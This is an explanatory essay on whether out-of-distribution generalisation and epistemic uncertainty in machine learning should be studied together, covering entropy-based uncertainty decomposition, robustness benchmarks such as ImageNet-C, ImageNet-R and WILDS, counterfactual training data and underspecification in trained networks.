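# Should out-of-distribution generalisation and epistemic uncertainty be studied together?

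## What out-of-distribution generalisation and epistemic uncertainty are

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples, and people then use it on inputs that may look different from those examples. For instance, engineers might train a driving model on video shot by day and then run it at night. We can then ask whether its predictions are still right, and whether its stated confidence drops where mistakes are likely. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution generalisation want the predictions to stay right on such inputs. Researchers who work on epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, want to measure how far the training data leave the answer undetermined.

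*UP-Fuse* (2026) ran almost exactly this test. It retrained several perception systems on 630 daytime scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and tested them on 15 night scenes. Three of the systems combined cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by laser and works in the dark. At night, these three scored 2.1 to 3.1 points lower than their LiDAR-only versions. They had learned to rely on daylight images and kept combining LiDAR with dark images that carried little information. A fourth system, which estimates how unreliable the camera is in each region and gives it less weight where it is unreliable, showed no such drop. The test was small, but it gives a first hint that the two questions may be linked.

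In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, began investigating a suspected defect in Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, in the software that should detect when poor visibility has degraded the system's performance and then warn the driver. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. The agency counted nine incidents, one of them fatal, and has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

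### Data unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs from a different distribution than the training data, while in-distribution data come from the same one. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the set of labels and the correct labelling rule stay the same, as when a model trained on daytime photos of cars is shown a car at night. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, so no label the model can give is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, and an image can show both at once, such as a photo of a bicycle at night given to a model trained only on daytime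 photos without bicycles.

OOD generalisation means predicting correctly on OOD data that still have a correct label in the model's label set. OOD detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses road images to show why the two conflict. Generalisation requires a model to be insensitive to a change in its input, while detection requires it to be sensitive to one. A model trained on cars in sunshine should ignore the weather and answer "car" when shown a car in snow, but it should decline to answer when shown a deer, for which it has no label.

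The definition of detection literally covers the snowy car too, since the training data contained no snow. Bai and colleagues avoid the clash by asking their detector to flag only unknown classes and let the snowy car through. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a similar division, in which researchers mostly test generalisation with covariate shift and detection with semantic shift. But there are good reasons to detect covariate shift as well. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of night driving, where performance may drop even if every category is familiar. So a detection result is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the testers counted as OOD.

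Researchers usually report detection results as an AUROC. A detector gives each input a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUROC doesn't measure whether the model labelled anything correctly.

A distribution is different from its support, which is the set of inputs it can produce. If one training drive in ten thousand took place at night, night images are in the support. Each is a rare sample, a realistic input that the training distribution produces very rarely. A test that consists entirely of night drives is still OOD, because night images are much more frequent in it than in the training data. A counterfactual sample is a realistic input in which one factor is changed and the others are kept, giving a combination absent from the training data.

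*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives an example of a counterfactual sample. A system learns to recognise the people in an office, each of whom always wears their own jacket. One day person A wears person B's jacket. The jacket is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and a system that relies on it will probably answer "B". Researchers rarely collected images like this one when, according to a footnote in the textbook, such data "did not matter so much".

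### Kinds of uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is how likely a prediction is to be wrong, whatever the reason. If a model has a 70% chance of being right about an image, its predictive uncertainty there is 30%. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help identify which predictions are wrong. Engineers can improve calibration by rescaling a model's confidence on held-out data from the training distribution, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) caution in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the rescaled model can still be confidently wrong once the data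 shift.

Most of the literature attributes predictive uncertainty to two sources. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the true labelling rule is known, because the input allows several answers. The textbook's example is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its official label is "desk", but it also shows a monitor and a coffee mug, which are ImageNet categories too. More photographs of cluttered desks would not remove the uncertainty, since they would have the same mixture of labels.

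Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. Mucsányi and colleagues say it arises when several of the models that training could produce fit the training data well. Authors usually call it reducible because suitable new data would rule out some of those models, though they disagree about what "reducible" should cover. The textbook uses the car that trained mostly on daylight video and then drives at night as an example of high epistemic uncertainty.

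Night driving involves both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Headlights, reflections and lit windows may be new to the model, and training on labelled night video would reduce this epistemic uncertainty. When a pedestrian is lost in an underexposed patch of the image, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because more video of the same kind can't recover the missing detail. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) introduced a benchmark of 201 night street images that rewards a model for being uncertain about regions that cannot be made out and confident about the rest.

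Accuracy figures alone do not separate the two sources. *FALCON* (2026), a camera-based system that maps which parts of the space around a car are occupied, scored 30.26 out of 100 on an overlap measure for daytime frames and 16.76 for night frames. These scores do not show how much of the gap is due to unfamiliar scenes and how much to dark pictures. The distinction matters when deciding what data to collect. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that engineers who collect new data wherever predictive uncertainty is high may waste effort on inputs that will always be ambiguous.

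Whether variability counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the models and input features one allows, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. For instance, the pedestrian in the dark patch is ambiguous in a camera image but may be clear in LiDAR data.

### Many models in place of one

A single network gives a probability for each label, but it doesn't show how differently another network that fits the training data equally well would have answered. To estimate this, engineers train an ensemble of several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and average their predictions. The networks tend to settle on different solutions that all fit the training data. Ensemble disagreement, meaning how much the predictions differ on one input, is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks are common, according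 to Gillis and Trappenberg, and they take five times as much computation and storage as one. The estimate can only reflect the solutions that training found. If all five networks learned to recognise jackets, they will all give the same wrong answer for person A.

Bayesian model averaging takes the same idea to its limit. It averages the predictions of all possible models in proportion to their posterior probability, which is how plausible each model is once the training data have been taken into account:

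p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the label, D the training data and w the weights that define one model. The integral can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks, so people approximate it. An ensemble can be viewed as a rough approximation that replaces the integral with a plain average over a handful of networks. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on fewer models and epistemic uncertainty shrinks. But Mucsányi and colleagues point out that, even with unlimited data, it persists in any region of realistic inputs that the sampling never covers.

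### Splitting the uncertainty in two

To put numbers on all this, researchers mostly use entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, in units called nats. It is zero when one label has probability 1. With two labels it peaks at ln 2, or 0.693, when both are equally likely. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) describes the entropy of the averaged prediction as the most widely accepted measure of the total, and a standard result of information theory divides it into two parts:

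total entropy = expected entropy given the model + mutual information between model and label

The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of each model's predictions, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is right, and represents epistemic uncertainty.

In the office example, suppose two models are equally plausible, one relying on faces and the other on jackets, and the photograph shows A in B's jacket. The face model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and the jacket model gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. The remaining 0.368 nats come from the disagreement between the models and are the epistemic part. If the photograph is instead so blurred that both models give "A" a probability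 of 0.5, the total is still 0.693 nats, but the models agree and the epistemic part is zero.

| Photograph and models | Probability of "A" from each model | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in B's jacket; one model relies on faces, the other on jackets | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A in B's jacket; both models rely on jackets | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

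The averaged prediction alone does not distinguish the top two rows. The ensemble in the bottom row, which learned only jackets, gives the wrong name with 90% confidence, and its measured epistemic uncertainty is zero.

The formula is one of several options. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, interpret the epistemic part as the loss a learner could expect to avoid if it knew the true label probabilities. Entropy corresponds to the logarithmic loss, but the interpretation also works for other losses. For the face model and the jacket model, the epistemic part is 0.32 out of a total of 0.5 with squared error, and 0.4 out of 0.5 with the error rate.

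Mutual information has also been criticised, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the complaint that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, a learner that finds every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible for "A" knows almost nothing, yet its mutual information is 0.193 nats, about half of what the face and jacket models produce. Hofman and colleagues note that the entropy-based measures are still the most common for classification.

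### Connected but not interchangeable

The swapped jacket example involves both generalisation and epistemic uncertainty. A system that generalises will give the right answer, "A", but this requires some reason to prefer faces to jackets. The training photographs provide none, because the two cues always appeared together in them. Epistemic uncertainty reflects this open choice but doesn't resolve it. Averaging the two models lowers the confidence to 50%, which is an appropriate warning but doesn't identify the person, whereas a single model that happened to rely on faces would get the name right without measuring any uncertainty.

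Mucsányi and colleagues cover the two subjects in separate chapters and discuss how they relate in section 4.3.1. They write that the subjects have many connections but "should not be treated interchangeably". They expect epistemic uncertainty to be high on OOD samples, and their argument is similar to the jacket example. Models that fit the same data agree on it, but they generally disagree on samples where cues that coincided in that data no longer do. However, whether a sample is OOD does not depend on any model, while epistemic uncertainty depends on which models are still plausible. They therefore accept OOD detection only as a proxy test of epistemic uncertainty.

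Researchers could study out-of-distribution generalisation and epistemic uncertainty together, on the grounds that the same gaps in the training data cause both wrong predictions and disagreement between models. They could study them apart, on the grounds that giving right answers and giving justified warnings are different goals that need different methods. Or they could keep the methods separate but test them on the same shifted data, measuring both whether a system is accurate and whether its uncertainty is higher on the inputs it gets wrong.

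## Why realistic unusual data were neglected and how robustness research changed that

The training photographs in the office example never showed person A in person B's jacket, although anyone in the office could easily have staged such a picture. Mucsányi and colleagues offer an explanation for gaps of this kind in footnote 12 of their textbook. The footnote accompanies a passage on epistemic uncertainty, where they recommend collecting and labelling realistic inputs that the training data underrepresent. They say that new types of realistic OOD data, such as counterfactual data, stayed OOD because they mattered little in the past and so nobody collected them. Robustness research has since become popular, they add, and performance on these data now matters a lot.

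They cite nothing in support, but the claim is testable. If low priority explains the gap, the makers of standard datasets should have left out unusual inputs they could easily have included, and such inputs should have appeared soon after researchers began to want them. If the inputs were too rare or too expensive to gather, researchers' growing interest would have made much less difference.

### Tests that resembled the training data

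Most widely used datasets draw their training and test sets from the same distribution, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *WILDS*. Such a test set repeats the coincidences of the training set. If each person wears the same jacket in both, a system can score well by recognising people by their jackets. Researchers who wanted a higher score had no reason to collect photographs of the same people in different jackets.

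ImageNet's collectors deliberately excluded paintings and drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction to ImageNet's annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Drawings of dogs and lighthouses were plentiful, but the collectors' decision to leave them out made every drawing OOD for models trained on ImageNet.

Uncertainty researchers had a similar habit. Testing a detector requires inputs from unknown classes, and the easiest source was another ready-made dataset. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, complain that earlier studies relied on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers). Those studies used either a second dataset or noisy and blurred copies of familiar images as outliers. One such test pairs handwritten digits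 with small pictures of clothing. A detector can separate those by crude differences in the pixels, so a high score is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar object on a road.

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz built a harder test, ImageNot, by dividing ImageNet. They ran its images through a trained network, averaged the network's internal features for each of the 1,000 classes, and repeatedly merged the most similar classes into a tree. They used 266 classes from one side of the tree for training and 266 from the other side as unknowns. Both sets come from the same collection, so a detector can't tell them apart by differences in how people gathered the images.

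They trained eight algorithms sixty times each and compared six measures of uncertainty. With the best measure, the entropy of the prediction, an ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.869. With an alarm threshold that about 5% of familiar images exceeded, it flagged only 38% of the images from unknown classes. An ensemble of five raised the AUROC to 0.874 but did not flag more of them. Measures specific to each algorithm did poorly, including ensemble disagreement, which they computed with the same formula as mutual information. The tree also puts similar-looking classes on the same side, so the unknown classes were probably easier to distinguish from the familiar ones than randomly chosen classes would have been.

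### Older work on shifted data

The footnote is too sweeping as a history of machine learning. Koh and colleagues call distribution shift a longstanding problem and cite a 2009 volume on it edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others. They also list earlier studies on sentiment analysis, land cover, object recognition and cell analysis, several of which supplied data for testing a model outside its training conditions. In 2011 the computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros published a paper on dataset bias, the ways an image collection misrepresents the visual world.

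So some researchers did care about realistic unusual data, and they collected it. Koh and colleagues say that the older datasets fell out of wide use partly because they were much smaller than modern ones. This suggests that the field left its shifted test data behind when it moved to large datasets, which differs from the footnote's explanation.

Speech recognition is an exception to the claim that nobody collected realistic unusual data. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, note that speech researchers had long concentrated on street noise and background chatter, and had several popular datasets of noisy test audio, one of them from 2000. Deployed speech recognisers inevitably encounter noise, so it mattered early and researchers collected data for it. This supports the explanation that researchers neglected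 such data elsewhere because unusual conditions had not yet become important.

Researchers may also have had less reason to look for unusual images while models still mislabelled many ordinary ones. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, mislabelled 43.5% of ordinary ImageNet images, and its successor ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9%.

### The cost of collecting unusual data

Unusual inputs take a lot of work to find because most of what a collector gathers is ordinary. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded 81,413 images of dragonflies and removed those that their classifiers could handle, which left 8,925. A further filter for variety reduced these to 1,452, from which they picked 80 by hand. Graduate students did this work over several months, and they memorised the list of classes so that they could reject images showing more than one.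 The team write that they could have selected hundreds more dragonflies if time had allowed, so labour, rather than a shortage of images, limited the number they collected.

In other fields, the obstacle is harder to remove than a lack of interest among machine-learning researchers. Koh and colleagues mention privacy laws that often prevent hospitals from sharing records, and field surveys that are too expensive to run in many of the countries where poverty maps would be most useful. The footnote's explanation holds up reasonably well for photographs of everyday objects, since a small team filled the gap once it wanted to, but cost and access probably explain more in medicine and poverty mapping.

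### Four benchmarks and their first scores

The change in computer vision is visible in a series of test sets published in 2019 and 2020. Hendrycks and Dietterich began with the method that took the least work. For ImageNet-C, they wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ordinary ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added, so the corrupted images keep their original labels and need no new annotation.

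Its score is easy to misread. For each type of corruption c, they add up a model's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

corruption error of the model on c = Σₛ Eₛ,c(model) / Σₛ Eₛ,c(AlexNet)

They average this over the 15 types and multiply by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means it made roughly 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images. That is about half its relative advantage on clean images, where it made 45% fewer errors.

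ImageNet-A, the dataset with the dragonflies, consists of real photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and a search engine, and deleted every picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly. They then chose 7,500 clear images from the rest. A different network, DenseNet-121, got about 2% of these right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal images of the same classes. The students reached an estimated 90% on the difficult images. Many of the failures involved spurious cues, such as hummingbird feeders that networks took for hummingbirds, or snow that they associated with shovels. The 2% is not a typical accuracy, because the team kept only images that both ResNet-50 networks got wrong, but it does show that networks of different designs share the same weaknesses.

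The same team made a companion set for detection, ImageNet-O, with 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 had labelled confidently even though they came from outside the usual 1,000 classes. Detectors performed near chance. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz object that these images come from heterogeneous sources whose statistics a classifier can easily pick up. That is hard to reconcile with the team's decision to draw the images from the larger version of ImageNet because its makers had collected it in the same way as the 1,000-class version.

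ImageNet-R reverses the old instruction to annotators. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched Flickr for cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos of 200 ImageNet classes, had crowd workers and then graduate students check the results, and kept 30,000 images. ResNet-50's accuracy was 92.1% on ordinary images of these classes but 36.1% on ImageNet-R. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by only a point. Distorting the training images in varied ways raised it by almost eleven points, even though the training set contained no drawings. But the tested distortion methods hardly helped on another of the team's new datasets, where a model trained on North American shopfronts had to classify French ones.

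WILDS extended the question beyond ImageNet. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to adapt ten datasets in which the shift arises in practice, such as when a tumour detector is used at a new hospital. Six of them are listed here with the scores of models trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | What changes at test time | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
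| Tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos (F1 score) | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in field images (accuracy) | New places and times | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use from satellite images (accuracy) | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic online comments (accuracy) | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
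| Code completion (accuracy) | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Three methods designed to handle distribution shifts improved results little and often made them worse. The exception was the comments task, where one method raised the worst group's score from 56.0 to 70.0.

As with night driving, part of a drop may come from images that are harder to read. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to pick out where the plants grow densely, whatever data the model was trained on. Where they could, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the new conditions, and tested both models on the same images. The wheat and land-use rows come from this comparison. The 13.7-point difference for wheat is an estimate of how much performance suitable training data would recover, and the remaining errors have other causes.

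The same check can show that a shift did not cause a model's poor performance. A model trained on records of New York police stops to predict whether a person carried a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training specifically on those groups did not help. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier data.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in the WILDS benchmark only if the shift lowered model performance. They examined but left out real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as changes of location in object recognition for driving. WILDS therefore gives a good idea of how much a realistic shift can lower performance, but not of how often this happens.

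### Robustness and monitoring as separate problems

By 2021 unusual data had a place on the research agenda. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a roadmap for the field, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divide the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness means withstanding hazards, including rare events and deliberate attacks. For example, a stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt, and one that a traffic officer holds upside down should be ignored. They ask for benchmarks with extreme and long-tail events, and for new sources of "highly unusual but helpful" data. Mucsányi and colleagues credit a similar attitude with changing what data people collect.

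The roadmap places anomaly detection and calibration under monitoring, which means identifying hazards. A researcher who followed it would work on OOD generalisation and on OOD detection and uncertainty under separate headings. But the headings overlap, since the section on calibration describes test data unlike the training data as the greater challenge, and the section on robustness suggests giving low confidence to adversarial anomalies. Dividing problems for a research agenda also doesn't imply that they need different methods.

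Dan Hendrycks was first author on the roadmap and on the papers that introduced all three ImageNet tests. In image recognition at least, a small group of people contributed much to "the rising popularity of the field" that Mucsányi and colleagues describe.

### How people make counterfactual data

Searching the web turns up rare inputs, but a specific combination of factors is easier to create than to find. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make only the necessary changes. One reviewer had described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and given three stars out of ten. In the edited version, the scene is one of the wildest ever and the film gets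 eight stars, but it is still a sports film.

Like the swapped jacket, such an edit separates spurious cues from the label. In the original reviews, for example, "horror" was correlated with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers had no reason to change these words, so the edited set contains favourable reviews of horror films, and the words no longer predict the label in the combined data.

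This editing was slow. Kaushik and colleagues gave each of 2,500 reviews to two workers, who took about five minutes per revision, or more than 400 hours in total. The researchers spent four weeks checking the results. The project, which also included a second dataset of sentence pairs, cost $10,778. That is a modest sum for a research group, but the review work produced only 2,440 edited reviews, from a collection of 50,000 originals.

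A small recurrent network trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 79.3% on original test reviews and 55.7% on edited ones, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on edited reviews and 62.5% on originals. Training on both gave about 82% on originals and 92% on edited reviews. BERT, a larger model already trained on a great deal of other text, lost much less when trained only on original reviews, falling from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on edited ones.

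Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use similar edits for testing. A contrast set starts from one input x, the pivot, and consists of inputs x′ that lie close to it, each with its correct label y′:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d is a measure of distance and ε a small limit. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly. For the sports film, it must label the original negative and the edit positive, so a model that reacts to the word "sports" gets no credit for being right about one of them. This standard is strict, since a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be consistent on only 66% of four-member sets. Gardner and colleagues expect expert-built sets to show much more accurately than a random sample whether a model has learned the task as people define it.

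### Whether training on counterfactual data helped

Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on text from other sources. Replacing half of the 3,400 original training reviews with edited ones raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Nearly all of their other models improved too. These gains are better evidence than the scores on edited reviews because they were measured on shifted data that nobody had edited.

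Results were less encouraging for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited sentence pairs to the training data improved generalisation, but that adding a similar number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. The edited pairs could also make models less robust to examples designed to be difficult. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, there is little reason to collect edits as training data. According to the paper, edited pairs are still useful as tests.

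Joshi and He (2021) also report negative findings in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. A lack of variety may be part of the problem. In the sentence-pair experiments, the improvement coincided with an increase in the number of different word sequences in the training data, and minimal edits add few of those. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write variations that stay close to the original review but may change more of it than minimal edits do. Training on these variations improved sentiment accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

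The edited texts may also be somewhat unnatural. BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77% of the time, so a model that fails on the edited reviews may be failing partly because their style is unusual. Overall, counterfactual data have been more reliable for exposing spurious cues than for removing them, and their value in training seems to depend on the task and on how varied the edits are.

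### When unusual data become training data

Whether an input is OOD depends on the training set, so the inputs in a benchmark stay OOD only if researchers agree not to train on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a model trained on the larger version of ImageNet that its images come from.

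Collecting a few examples does not remove the difficulty, though, because inputs that are rare in training can still dominate a test. In the WILDS comments task, for example, every demographic group in the test also appeared in the training data, but accuracy for the worst group was still 36 points below the average. Mucsányi and colleagues themselves write of collecting "many" OOD samples.

Models trained on the open web make OOD tests even harder to interpret, because nobody has filtered their training data as ImageNet's annotators did. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, did far better than earlier models on the OOD tests designed for ImageNet. This could be because it had learned to generalise or because it had already seen what the tests contain. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues had faced the same ambiguity in 2020. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images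 could improve results on ImageNet-R, but they did not count this as a success for pretraining because Instagram is full of drawings and cartoons like those in the test.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing from the web data any images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own training images did, then training new models on the rest. Performance did not drop significantly, and the new models still generalised far better than ImageNet models of matched performance, so the removed images cannot fully explain CLIP's generalisation.

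But removing look-alikes of the test images does not remove every image in the same style, so a model can still learn what a cartoon dog looks like without ever seeing one that resembles a particular test image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used automatic classifiers to sort training images into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. Renditions made up a much larger share of LAION, a public collection of web images, than of ImageNet, and the pruned training set from the 2023 experiment still contained many of them. The paper concludes that earlier scores for generalising to new visual styles are very probably inflated. The two results are compatible. Together they suggest that CLIP did not depend on near-copies of the test images, but they leave open how well it would perform on a style it had never seen.

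The first scores on ImageNet-R and similar benchmarks mostly come from models trained on ImageNet, so they do not show what models can do in 2026. A high score is also harder to interpret today than in 2020, unless one knows what the model was trained on. Researchers have begun to make OOD benchmarks for today's web-scale vision models, such as *LAION-C* (2025).

The same difficulty affects tests of uncertainty. If a model was trained only on photographs, its epistemic uncertainty about a cartoon dog should be high, and a detector that fails to flag the cartoon is wrong. But if the training data included many cartoons, low uncertainty may be justified, and a benchmark that still counts the cartoon as OOD will score a correct answer as an error.

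## The case for studying the two together

The main reason to study OOD generalisation and epistemic uncertainty together is that both depend on the training data. For example, whether a model recognises a cartoon dog, and whether it should be highly uncertain about the dog, both depend on what it was trained on. Several rules often fit every training example. The model's accuracy on OOD data then depends on which of these rules it learns, while the spread among them is the epistemic uncertainty. On this view, both problems have the same cause, and the same new labels could fix both.

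### Colour and shape

Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the problem with what they call a diagonal dataset, in which two cues always vary together. In a two-class version, every training image shows either a red circle, labelled A, or a blue square, labelled B. A model can classify the images by colour or by shape, and either rule scores 100% on the training images and on any test set like them. But on a blue circle, the colour rule gives B and the shape rule gives A.

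If the user wants the images classified by shape, the shape rule scores 100% on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. The colour rule scores 50%, because it gets every blue circle and red square wrong. Nothing in the training images favours shape over colour, and Mucsányi and colleagues call the task unsolvable without further information. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point about a small network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture.

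Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to the two rules. Each rule gives its predicted label a probability of 1, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. On a blue circle, the averaged prediction is 50% for each label. The total entropy is therefore ln 2, the maximum for two labels, and all of it is epistemic. A single blue circle labelled "A" eliminates the colour rule and reduces the epistemic uncertainty to zero. The remaining rule classifies all four combinations correctly.

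The example is a little too neat, because two more rules also fit the training images:

| Rule | Blue circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|
| A if it is red | B | A |
| A if it is a circle | A | B |
| A only if it is both red and a circle | B | B |
| A if it is red or a circle | A | A |

If all four rules are equally plausible, the epistemic uncertainty is again ln 2 on each unseen combination. Labelling a blue circle "A" leaves two rules, which give red squares different labels. The epistemic uncertainty is now zero on blue circles but still ln 2 on red squares, so it identifies a red square as the next image the learner needs labelled.

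### Underspecification in trained networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for underspecification in real systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak if the infection lasts five days, and about 48% if it lasts twenty. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would both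 improve the forecast and remove the uncertainty.

For image recognition, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. They then stress-tested the copies on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

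| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. Pairs of copies also disagreed more under distribution shift, giving different labels to 51% of ObjectNet images but only 25% of ordinary images of the same classes.

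A result from medical imaging may be the best support for studying the two together. Researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Two copies were almost identically calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type. Accuracy also varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. The training data therefore did not determine how accurate the network would be on the new camera or how far its confidence could be trusted.

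Still, the spread between copies is small compared with the losses they share. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated images, and even an unusually lucky seed would reduce that loss by only a few points. Some of the loss is unavoidable because pixelation destroys detail. The rest could come from rules that nearly every copy learned. D'Amour and colleagues call changing the seed a conservative probe because it produces only some of the models that would fit the data.

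They also distinguish underspecification from failures that occur even when the training data single out one best model. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that surgeons draw around lesions doctors consider cancerous. The ink can reflect information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use it. Every model trained well on these photographs would make the same mistakes when the ink was absent, and training on more photographs of the same kind would only make the models more confident. The common-cause argument for studying the two together doesn't cover such cases.

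Later work has found underspecification in newer systems. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The 25 reward models it tested were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on shifted data. When used to pick the best of sixteen answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time.

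*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that adapt to unlabelled test images by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs on heavily blurred images, differing only in seed, ended with nearly the same average entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249. Their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so a single run's confidence would not have shown whether it was one of the more accurate ones.

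### When every model takes the same shortcut

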